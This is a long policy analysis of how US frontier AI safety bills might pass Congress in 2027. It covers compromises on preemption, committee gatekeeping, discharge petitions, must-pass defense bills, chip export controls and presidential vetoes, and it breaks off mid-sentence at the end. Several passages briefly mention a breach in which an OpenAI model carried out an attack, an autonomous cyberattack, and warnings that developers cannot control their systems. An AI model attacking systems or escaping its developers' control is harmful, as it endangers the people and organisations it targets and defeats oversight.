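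Utah's bill, Fiefia's HB 286, fared worse. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 15 days. It would also have let whistleblowers sue and required a child protection plan for popular chatbots. These duties were similar to California's, and a House committee approved them without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Weakening it further would probably have gained Fiefia little, because the administration had ruled out amendments.

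Sponsors can also lose provisions after a bill becomes law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department later sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado's law covered a wider range of AI uses than the frontier bills do, but a federal law could face the same pressure.

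### When to compromise

A concession is worth making if it wins a vote the bill needs and leaves the important duties in place. Before weakening the bill, its champions should ask which senators would vote yes in return. Support from a company or trade group may help persuade those senators, but it doesn't replace any of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

Suppose a ceiling would bring in eight Republican senators but drive away six of the 56 Democrats. The bill would get 58 votes and fail. With a floor that brought in four Republicans and kept every Democrat, it would get the 60 it needs. But if the ceiling lost only three Democrats, the bill would get 61 votes, and the ceiling would be the safer choice. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the negotiations knows the real ones. The bill doesn't need Obernolte's vote in the House, but his support could make it easier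 for Republican senators to vote yes.

Some concessions would weaken the bill very little. Schruers told the December panel that lawmakers need to define what an AI audit measures, and suggested building on the work of established standards bodies. A company that must pass an audit can fairly ask to know the test in advance, and clear criteria would also make it harder for a friendly auditor to approve poor work. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, while the verifiers see the full records.

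Preemption is a much bigger concession, but its terms can limit the damage. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the July bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write several of the main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If preemption took effect first, developers could spend months or years with neither the state laws nor their federal replacements in force.

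Parshall found a similar gap. Companies might challenge the transparency rules in court as a violation of free speech, and nothing in the July bill ends the preemption if they win. States would then be unable to replace those rules with their own. He thinks one sentence tying the preemption to the federal duties could fix this.

If champions have to accept a ceiling on state rules, they should insist that it start only when the federal rules take effect and end if a court strikes those rules down. Developers would still have a single national standard while the federal rules were in force. A negotiator who rejects even these conditions probably cares more about removing state rules than about having a uniform standard.

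It is harder to tell when a law has become too weak, because a bill can keep all its headings while losing most of its force. The July bill's coverage rules, for example, let officials raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. The power to raise them protects small companies as computing gets cheaper. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could extend the law to them.

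The safety standard has a similar weakness. Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases or earn hundreds of billions of dollars could use those benefits to justify a substantial risk. Officials could interpret the standard strictly, but a champion who wants a firm limit on risk should ask for one that doesn't loosen as a model becomes more valuable.

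A $1 million daily fine won't deter a developer if nobody can establish that it broke the law, so enforcement depends on money and the power to investigate. Under the July bill, an incident report would need to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless officials later require more. According to Parshall, the office receiving the reports couldn't demand documents or compel anyone to answer questions. Its head would be a political appointee without a fixed term or a dedicated budget.

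Industry critics would answer that investigators and open-ended standards make regulation expensive and unpredictable. They have a point about duties that change with each new appointee, since a company could waste a lot of effort preparing for demands that never come. That is a reason to define the investigators' powers carefully in the bill. Without those powers, a dishonest developer could report very little while a careful one paid the full cost of complying.

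Champions should compare any deal with existing state laws. Developers already have duties in California and will have them in New York when the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. If talks in Congress fail, those laws remain, and companies that want a single national rule will still need Congress to pass one. A federal ceiling that requires less than the states do would be worse for safety than no bill, even if it passed with 80 votes. A modest federal floor would add protection in states that have none and still let states require more.

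## Getting the bill to a vote

A bill with enough support to pass can still fail because it never gets a vote. In the House, committee chairs and majority leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they don't have to explain why they don't schedule one. In the Senate, a single member can cause long delays.

### Who can stop a bill

The Speaker can refer a House bill to several committees at once. The American AI Security Act went to two, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Each committee can hold the bill up unless the Speaker sets a deadline, so a bill that touches fewer subjects has fewer chairs to satisfy.

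A committee chair who dislikes a bill can refuse to schedule a hearing, and the majority leaders can keep a bill from a floor vote even after its committee approves it. The House Rules Committee, which the Speaker effectively controls, also decides which amendments members may offer to most major bills, so leaders can block popular amendments as well as popular bills. They could, for example, allow a vote on a bill that bars states from setting stricter AI safety rules than the federal ones, but not on an amendment that would let states do so.

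Senate chairs have less power, because the majority leader can bring a bill to the floor without a committee's approval. But any senator can place a hold by telling her party's leader that she will object to taking up or passing the bill by unanimous consent. The leader can get past a hold with cloture, but he may need one cloture vote to start debate and another to end it, with waiting periods and up to 30 hours of debate each time. A determined opponent can use up a week or more that the leader wanted for nominations or spending bills, so even a bill with 70 supporters may never get a vote.

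### Why leaders block bills that would pass

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argue that members of the majority party give their leaders control of the agenda partly to avoid votes that would split the party. If a bill passes with the minority's votes and a few from the majority, most of the majority's members lose in a chamber they control, on a subject that may divide them from their voters. Cox and McCubbins say a party is rolled when a bill passes despite the opposition of most of its members. They found that over more than a century, the House majority was rolled on only a few percent of final passage votes, and the minority far more often.

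The invented scale used earlier for strictness, with current law at 2, shows when leaders would block a bill. Suppose the middle member of a Republican House is at 4 and the middle Republican is at 2.5. If leaders allow a vote, members will amend the bill until it reaches 4, which most of the House prefers to current law. But the middle Republican is only half a point from current law and 1.5 points from the bill, so the leaders keep it off the floor. In general, they block a bill when

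|q − M| < |F − M|

where q is current law, M is the middle member of the majority party and F is the middle member of the whole chamber.

Now suppose Democrats control the House, with its middle member at 6 and the middle Democrat at 7.5. The middle Democrat is 5.5 points from current law but only 1.5 from the bill, so the party's leaders want a vote. By this reasoning, the change of majority in January should do more to get a safety bill to the floor than any number of new cosponsors.

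But the same logic could stop a bill with a federal ceiling. If every Republican and 45 Democrats supported one, it would have 218 votes, but most Democrats would oppose it. Hakeem Jeffries would have a good reason to keep it off the floor.

Keith Krehbiel objects that rolls, in which a bill passes against the votes of most of the majority party, could be rare even if leaders had no special power. The majority party contains most of the chamber, so its members will usually be on the winning side. Leaders also block bills because they think them unwise. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write AI rules than the people developing the technology, according to Common Dreams. Majority Leader Steve Scalise had pushed for federal preemption, according to an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Both men had reason to leave the safety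 bills alone even if those bills would not have split their party.

### The 2026 package in committee

Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page June draft also covered research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and workforce programs, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it into 11 bills instead. Saxena says in one place that all 11 cleared the House Science Committee in July, and in another that only the bills assigned to that committee did. None had reached the floor by September 17.

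The FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety duties, went separately to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December. By early December there was no public report of a hearing or a floor vote, and Trahan was rewriting the bill without Obernolte's agreement. Lieu's kill switch bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast.

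Splitting the draft let the research and training bills move without waiting for a deal on state laws. But members can now vote for several AI bills without taking a position on the more difficult issues of audits and emergency powers.

Energy and Commerce had time for other subjects. Its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, said the committee had held 18 hearings with 81 witnesses on energy permits in this Congress (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Rules Committee Hearing*). President Trump signed a permitting law on December 3. In July the committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill to protect households from the cost of powering data centers, and 44 to 0 for a similar one, according to EIN Presswire's *The House Committee on Energy and Commerce Advances 17 Bills*. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since the FRONTIER Act arrived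 only on July 23. But the committee could clearly move quickly on AI when a bill dealt with electricity prices and nobody opposed it.

House committee chairs change in January. Zoe Lofgren is poised to lead the Science Committee. AI is one of her priorities, though she expects partisanship to make it harder to work on than quantum computing or fusion, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Frank Pallone is the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce and would normally become its chairman. Both sit on Jeffries's AI commission. A panel of House Democrats recommends chairs and the whole caucus votes on them, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), so Democrats who champion AI safety laws have some say in who becomes chair.

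Just after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked party leaders to give key chairmanships only to members who support binding rules, oppose preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from industry super PACs (Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). The first two conditions help predict how a chair would treat a safety bill. The third is less reliable because super PACs can support members who never asked for help.

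### The fight over a select committee

Some champions want a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to AI. Sen. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Senate leaders for one on September 9. Sen. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico followed on September 24, promising it would "complement, not displace" the existing committees (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu and Rep. Bill Foster of Illinois had already discussed a House version with Jeffries (Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, support a joint committee of both chambers.

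Supporters of a select committee want one place to negotiate a bill that would otherwise pass through several committees. A select committee could also hire experts and keep them, which a caucus or an informal working group can't easily do. Members who champion AI safety laws but don't chair a committee would gain staff, a platform and perhaps subpoena power.

The existing chairs would lose some of their control over AI, which brings them publicity, donations and credit for any law. Semafor reported in November that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, said he wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labor committee, didn't immediately endorse it. Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from his Commerce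 Committee and others "makes no sense", the AP reported.

The chairs have reasonable arguments against a new AI committee, apart from wanting to keep their jurisdiction. Their staffs know the agencies that would enforce a law, while a new committee could spend months hiring. Congress's earlier special AI panels, Schumer's working group and the House task force, also produced reports and proposals but no law on frontier models.

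The new committee's usefulness would depend largely on whether it could write legislation. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on climate change over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce. The select committee could hold hearings but not send bills to the floor. The climate bill that passed the House in 2009 came out of Energy and Commerce, after Henry Waxman took the chairmanship from Dingell. In 2002, by contrast, the House gave a select committee power over the bill to create the Department of Homeland Security. That committee collected recommendations from the standing committees and sent a single bill to the floor within weeks.

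A select committee like the 2007 one might bring champions attention but also delay their bill, because members could wait for the committee's findings. The 2002 model would help more, but the chairs would resist it most. Jeffries could get some of the same benefit by setting deadlines for every committee that receives the bill. The chairs would keep their jurisdictions but couldn't hold the bill indefinitely.

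House Democrats would formally create a select committee through the rules they adopt in January, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains. Jeffries hadn't ruled one out when he last spoke about it in October, and Schumer hasn't taken a position.

### Two technology bills that stalled

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest online platforms from favoring their own products over competitors'. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, led it in the Senate. The Judiciary Committee approved it 16 to 6 in January 2022, with five Republicans in favor. Its sponsors said it had the votes to pass, but Schumer, then majority leader, reportedly told donors that July that it didn't have the 60 votes it needed. He never brought the bill to a vote, so it's unclear whether it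 would have passed.

Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising against it. But some Democrats had their own doubts. Four senators, including Luján and Wyden, worried that platforms might face lawsuits for removing harmful posts and asked Klobuchar to change the text. Others reportedly didn't want a difficult vote before the midterms. Schumer also had little floor time, and using a week of it on a bill that divided his party would have been hard to justify even if no company had lobbied him.

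The Kids Online Safety Act got further. It would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as the promotion of eating disorders. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, as part of a larger bill. A House committee approved a changed version in September, but Johnson never brought it to the floor, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

Meta and Google lobbied against that bill too. Johnson said he supported its purpose but found the details troubling, and other House Republicans feared that it would lead platforms to censor conservative views. Civil liberties and LGBTQ groups worried about a different kind of censorship. The 91 Senate votes didn't ensure the bill's passage because the objections that mattered most came from Republicans, who controlled the House.

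In both cases, lobbying and members' own objections pointed in the same direction, so we can't tell from the record which one stopped the bill. A third case helps a little, because leaders of both parties wanted the bill and lobbying failed to stop it. In March 2024, eight days after it was introduced, a bill to force the sale of TikTok passed the House despite an intense campaign by the company, and it became law the next month. TikTok was an easier target, though, because it had a Chinese owner and its American competitors stood to gain.

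Lobbying is probably most effective when a leader who can block a vote already has a reason to hesitate. Lobbyists can give him objections, find colleagues who share them and make delay look responsible. A bill's champions can reduce that risk by answering objections from members of the leader's party before asking for floor time. For the frontier bills in 2027, those members will mostly be Democrats worried about state laws.

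### Forcing a vote

House members can go around their leaders with a discharge petition. Once a committee has held a bill for 30 legislative days (days when the House is in session), a member can file a petition to take the bill out of the committee's hands. The petition needs 218 signatures, and the names are public. Members usually use it to discharge a special rule that sets the terms of debate, which stops leaders from loading the bill with hostile amendments. Most petitions fail, partly because signing one defies the leaders who assign committee seats and schedule members' other bills.

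Two that succeeded show what it takes.

| Step | Campaign finance reform | Epstein files |
|---|---|---|
| Petition begins | July 2001 | September 2, 2025 |
| Signatures when it stalled | a few short of 218 | 217 |
| 218th signature | January 24, 2002 | November 12, 2025 |
| Republicans who signed | 20 | 4 |
| House vote | 240–189 on February 14 | 427–1 on November 18 |
| Senate approval | 60–40 on March 20 | unanimous consent |
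| President signs | March 27, 2002 | November 19, 2025 |

Republican Chris Shays and Democrat Marty Meehan led the campaign finance bill in the House. It would ban the unlimited "soft money" donations that parties then accepted. The House had passed earlier versions in 1998 and 1999. In July 2001, Republican leaders proposed rules for debate that the bill's supporters thought would kill it, and the House voted the rules down. When the leaders then refused to schedule the bill, conservative Democrats started a petition.

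The petition gathered more than 200 signatures and then stalled. That winter Enron, an energy company that had given heavily to politicians, collapsed in an accounting scandal, which made it harder for members to explain a refusal to sign. The last few signed in January. The petition worked because a majority already supported the bill. The Senate had also passed a similar bill, so signing could lead to a law.

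The second petition concerned the Justice Department's records on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking who died in jail in 2019. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, and Ro Khanna wanted to force their release. Every House Democrat signed, along with Massie and three other Republicans: Lauren Boebert, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Nancy Mace. By late September the petition had 217 signatures.

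Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat who had won a special election on September 23, had promised to be the 218th signer. Johnson didn't swear her in until November 12, when the House returned from a long break during a government shutdown. She signed that day. Trump had pressed the Republican signers to withdraw, but a few days after Grijalva signed, he told his party to vote for the bill.

This petition needed only four Republicans to sign because their party's majority was so narrow. It was also for a measure that few members wanted to vote against publicly. Once a vote was certain, almost everyone joined the winning side, as senators had done in the 99–1 vote on state AI laws.

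A petition can force a vote in the House but not in the Senate. In December 2025, four Republicans joined House Democrats to force a vote on extending health insurance subsidies, and the House passed the bill in January 2026. Two of the four were Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who signed September's bipartisan AI letter, and Mike Lawler, who cosponsors the bill for NSA reviews. An AI petition would need Republicans like them in a closely divided House, though Fitzpatrick lost his seat in November.

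It is probably too late for a discharge petition in this Congress, because the House has been away for much of the time since July. From January, the 260 Democrats could supply the 218 signatures without Republicans. They are unlikely to defy a Speaker of their own party, but the threat of a petition might persuade him to overrule a slow committee chair. Supporters of a federal ceiling could also use a petition if 45 Democrats joined the 173 Republicans.

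### When an incident opens the way

Scandals and accidents can change what gatekeepers are willing to block. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon called such moments policy windows. For a while, a problem has attention, a proposal is ready and the politics are favorable. If nobody has a workable bill before the window closes, attention moves elsewhere.

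The 1962 drug amendments are a good example. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, had been investigating drug companies since 1959. By June 1962, the Judiciary Committee had cut his bill, removing much of what he wanted. On July 15, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept a sedative called thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. President John F. Kennedy asked for a stronger bill, the Senate passed one 78 to 0 in August, and he signed the final law in October.

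The law's most important change was to make companies prove that new drugs worked, although thalidomide's problem was that it wasn't safe. Kefauver got that provision because it was already written and being debated when the news about thalidomide broke. But Congress left out his proposals to weaken drug patents and bring down prices.

Laws passed this way can do serious harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and harmed patients overall. Others replied that the decline had started earlier and that many of the missing drugs were of little use. His criticism is still a good reason to work out the details of an AI bill before an accident, when members have time to consider what it would delay.

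OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach in July had some of the same effect. House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the kill switch bill two days later, though the FRONTIER Act grew out of the June draft. Most of the activity came in September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and publicly warned that developers were building systems they couldn't control. Josh Hawley opened a Senate subcommittee investigation of the breach, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI asking for information. Hindustan Times reported that Klobuchar was working on a bill to test models for biological and nuclear threats, and that she and Cruz both hoped it would gain support.

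House members pressed their leaders as well. The ten signers of the bipartisan letter complained that OpenAI took about a week to learn of its model's attack, according to FedScoop. Another 107 Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the election recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). He canceled a day of votes instead and sent members home early. The Democrats' request was popular and carried no political risk for them, since a Republican Speaker would take the blame for refusing. Six weeks later, the kill switch bill had only 12 cosponsors. In January the Democrats' own leaders will control the schedule, which will make it easier to see how many of the 107 will support a particular bill.

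By early December none of this had produced a law. The harm was less visible than in 1962, with no reported injuries. Members also had several competing proposals, none of which had been through a committee, as Kefauver's bill had. But opposition from Trump and Speaker Johnson was probably a bigger obstacle. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and Johnson wanted the companies to help write any rules, whereas Kennedy had pushed Congress to go further. Then, just as attention peaked, the House left until November.

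Opponents also questioned the warnings. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that give to liberal causes and warn that AI could destroy civilization. Coxon said the decision to quit was his own. Such doubts can help lawmakers who control the schedule justify a delay, and they are easier to spread about a prediction than about something that has already happened.

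The breach hasn't been forgotten, though. In late November, Fitzpatrick cited an autonomous cyberattack when he called on Congress to act (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*). Democrats will control the committees and the floor in 2027, and champions could respond much faster to another serious incident that year if a committee has already held hearings and agreed on a text.

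## Must-pass bills, the president and the calendar

Members of Congress who can't get floor time for a bill can try to attach it to one that leaders have to bring up anyway. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than half a century, and it has to keep renewing the government's funding. Unrelated measures regularly become law as part of these must-pass bills. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 made the families of firefighters who die of job-related cancers eligible for federal benefits, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025).

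### How a measure gets into the defense bill

The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version of the defense bill. The senior members of both committees then negotiate a single text with party leaders, mostly in private. If a measure falls under another committee's authority, the negotiators normally want that committee's leaders to approve it. Both chambers vote on the finished text, usually with no chance to amend it.

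By that point, a member who dislikes one provision can only accept it or vote against the whole bill, including the troops' pay raise and anything she added for her own district. In Krehbiel's terms, she compares the whole bill with current law. If the rest of the bill is worth 10 to her, a provision worth −2 won't change her vote. A safety measure that only 52 senators favor could therefore become law as part of a bill that gets 80 votes.

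But a few negotiators can remove a measure without a vote. They are most likely to if the White House or a committee leader objects, or if the measure could lose the package votes. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers of AI chips before foreign ones. The White House opposed it, and negotiators took it out of the defense bill, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had lobbied hard against it.

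Opponents of AI regulation have tried the same route. They put a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the 2025 tax and spending bill, which moved under budget reconciliation. That procedure avoids the filibuster but allows only provisions with a real effect on federal spending or revenue, so the Senate version tied the ban to broadband grants. After the Senate removed the ban, Republican leaders tried to put preemption in the defense bill for 2026 and failed again. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that Congress had "twice correctly decided not to pursue" the policy.

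Democrats will be able to use reconciliation themselves in 2027. They might be able to fund an oversight office that way, but an audit requirement has too little to do with the budget to qualify. Trump could also veto the bill.

### Chip controls in the 2027 defense bill

The Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 includes three measures on China's access to AI chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). All three have support from both parties.

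| Bill | Leading supporters | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Rep. Brian Mast (R-Fla.), Sens. Jim Banks (R-Ind.) and Elizabeth Warren (D-Mass.) | Bars sales of the most advanced chips to China and gives Congress more oversight of export licenses |
| Chip Security Act | Reps. Bill Huizenga (R-Mich.) and Bill Foster (D-Ill.) | Requires a way to track exported AI chips |
| MATCH Act | Sen. Pete Ricketts (R-Neb.) | Presses allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China |

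In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. Eight days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). That version set two thresholds of chip power. Exporters would need a license for chips above the lower threshold and couldn't sell China chips above the higher one. Congress could also block a license by passing a joint resolution. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill and endorsed a post arguing that it would limit the president's freedom to act.

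In September, Nvidia and its rival AMD asked the administration to have the chip provisions removed from the defense bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The same tactic had worked against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier.

Then a scandal weakened Nvidia's position. On October 29, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Beijing called the espionage claims unfounded. Huang resigned on November 12 but returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Mast released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips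 for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May, according to Lau and colleagues.

By December 4, negotiators had agreed to include all three bills. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, and Trump had to sign it.

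The negotiators hadn't released the final text, and descriptions of it differ. According to Lau and colleagues, a November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, so the negotiators may have shortened it. They also softened the MATCH Act, which would now let foreign companies service restricted equipment already in China with American permission.

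The AI OVERWATCH Act had been in the Senate's defense bill since July, so the scandal can't be the main reason for this progress. It probably mattered most in the final negotiations, where private lobbying had earlier killed the GAIN AI Act. This time the White House added its own language on Chinese companies that rent chips in overseas data centers.

The chip bills face a serious objection. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting for the 1998 defense bill, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He fears that chip controls will help Huawei. Its shipments of AI chips within China rose from just over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026, though they might have grown anyway, because Beijing wants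 Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But the satellite rule shows how long a mistake in a must-pass bill can last, since Congress didn't let the president relax it until the defense act for fiscal year 2013.

### Why chip controls moved first

Competition with China is the argument that hurts safety bills most among Republicans, but it helps the chip bills. Trump says that requirements on American developers would help China, while a senator can vote for the chip bills as a way to slow China down.

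Congress can also tighten chip controls without creating a regulator, because the Commerce Department already licenses chip exports. States don't run their own export controls, so there is no fight over preemption. The chip bills' sponsors had spent longer on their texts. Banks could build on a bill that had failed the year before, while the FRONTIER Act was less than five months old in early December.

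Committee politics helped too. Mast sponsored one of the bills and chairs the House committee that handles export controls. Duties on frontier AI developers would have needed approval from the leaders of other committees, including Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce and had blocked Mark Warner's safety bill.

A requirement that the NSA test whether AI models can help with cyberattacks could fit a future defense bill more easily than yearly audits of a company's safety plan, because it is closer to the armed services committees' usual work. The 2026 act already requires intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI models they use, as Lau and colleagues noted in their December 2025 roundup. Supporters in Congress could extend those tests to every frontier model the government buys, but a developer could avoid them by not selling to the government.

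### What Trump has signed and said

Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a law that sets a light national standard and forbids conflicting state laws. Until Congress passes one, the order directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

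The order also told Trump's advisers to draft legislation, but barred them from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI. Frontier safety laws aren't on that list, but it ends with "other topics as shall be determined", so the White House could add them without reversing the order.

Trump's June 2026 order allows voluntary government access to new models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* reported that Sacks persuaded Trump to drop a stricter order in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared AI attacks on banks, and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, then got him to sign the weaker one. A classified test determines which models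 the order covers. In September, advocates were still asking Trump to publish the details of the voluntary system, according to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

The same officials kept pressing for more oversight during the summer. Mark Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk stalled the officials' plan for an industry-funded regulator. On September 14, Trump said the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president".

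Two weeks later Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no common testing method and lets the companies choose their auditors, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. But the signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

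### What could win his signature

A bill based on the accord would have the best chance, because Trump could present it as his own policy and the six companies have already publicly accepted its main duties. Its champions would have to add standards for auditors, incident reports and penalties, or the law would achieve little beyond the voluntary promises. They should probably leave out any requirement for government approval before release, since the June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

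Trump might object less to an emergency power to suspend a model than to an independent regulator, because his own commerce secretary would hold the power. This is only a guess, and the executives who stalled the earlier plan would probably oppose such a power. State law is the harder problem, because Trump wants federal law to stop states from setting stricter rules, while many Democrats will accept only a federal minimum that states can exceed.

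The permitting law Trump signed on December 3 suggests another approach. It requires new data centers to plan how to pay for their extra electricity or build their own supply (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). In return, Trump got faster approval for energy projects and data centers. The House passed the bill 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor (The Ritz Herald, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, 2026). Trump thanked its Democratic sponsors by name at the signing.

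Champions could likewise pair safety duties with something the president wants, such as money for cyber defense. But technology companies welcomed the permitting law, so it is weak evidence that he would sign a safety bill they dislike.

### When Congress can override a veto

Congress overrode one of Trump's vetoes in his first term. On December 23, 2020, he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability. He also objected to renaming military bases that honored Confederate officers. The House overrode the veto 322 to 87 on December 28, and the Senate did so 81 to 13 on January 1, 2021.

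Circumstances favored an override. Both chambers had already passed the bill by more than two-thirds, most members wanted it for reasons unrelated to the president's complaints, and he had less than three weeks left in office. Even so, Cruz and Josh Hawley voted to uphold the veto. A standalone frontier safety bill would have none of these advantages in 2027. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, supporters would need a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans.

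A veto override would be more realistic if the safety duties were part of a defense bill that most Republicans wanted. But Trump's staff would try to remove the duties during negotiations, which would be easier than vetoing the bill. Democrats will control both chambers in 2027 and could refuse. If the negotiators believed two-thirds of each chamber would vote to override a veto, they would have less reason to give in.

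An override also can't make a president enforce a law. The 2021 defense act included the Corporate Transparency Act, which made companies tell the Treasury Department who really owned them. Its supporters had worked for more than a decade to pass it against opposition from business groups. In March 2025, during Trump's second term, the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. Officials could severely weaken an AI law in a similar way if Congress gave them broad power to grant exemptions.

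### The calendar

This Congress's unfinished bills lapse on January 3, 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce the same texts, but each bill gets a new number and has to go through committee again. The Obernolte-Trahan bills that the House Science Committee approved in July will lose that approval. Their sponsors can still use the record of past hearings, and a new chair can move quickly if the negotiations are finished.

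The lame duck session can still pass the defense bill and keep the government funded. It is very unlikely to pass a frontier safety law, because Republicans still control the House and Senate floors and the defense negotiations are almost over. The president could also pocket veto any bill that reaches him after December 22. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or send it back. If Congress adjourns for good before then, he can kill the bill by not signing it, and Congress can't override him.

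| Date | Event | Opening for a safety bill |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | New Congress begins | Sponsors reintroduce their bills |
| Late March 2027 | Government funding may run out, if Congress agrees to the stopgap now under discussion | Money for federal testing |
| Spring and summer 2027 | Committees usually write the next defense bill | Testing or reporting duties |
| September 30, 2027 | Fiscal year ends | More funding decisions |
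| December 2027 | Congress usually finishes the defense bill | Final negotiations over added measures |
| March 2028 onward | Congressional primaries | Less floor time, more fear of attacks |
| November 7, 2028 | Presidential and congressional elections | Another lame duck session follows |

The March funding deadline probably comes too soon for detailed duties on developers. The defense bill is a better target, especially if a committee holds hearings in the winter and settles the text by summer. If that attempt fails, sponsors can try again the next year.

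By 2028, members will be spending more time in their districts, and leaders will be less willing to schedule votes that divide their party. The AI funds will also be choosing targets for the primaries. Waiting could still work, because Congress often passes more laws in its second year than in its first, many of them in the final weeks. Trump will also be about to leave office in December 2028, as he was when Congress overrode his veto. But a member who waits until then will have little time to try again before her bill lapses.

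### A modest law now or a stronger one later

Suppose Trump would sign a law in 2027 that requires audits and incident reports but gives the government no power to stop a model. Its champions have to judge whether it would make a stronger law less likely. The modest law is the better choice if

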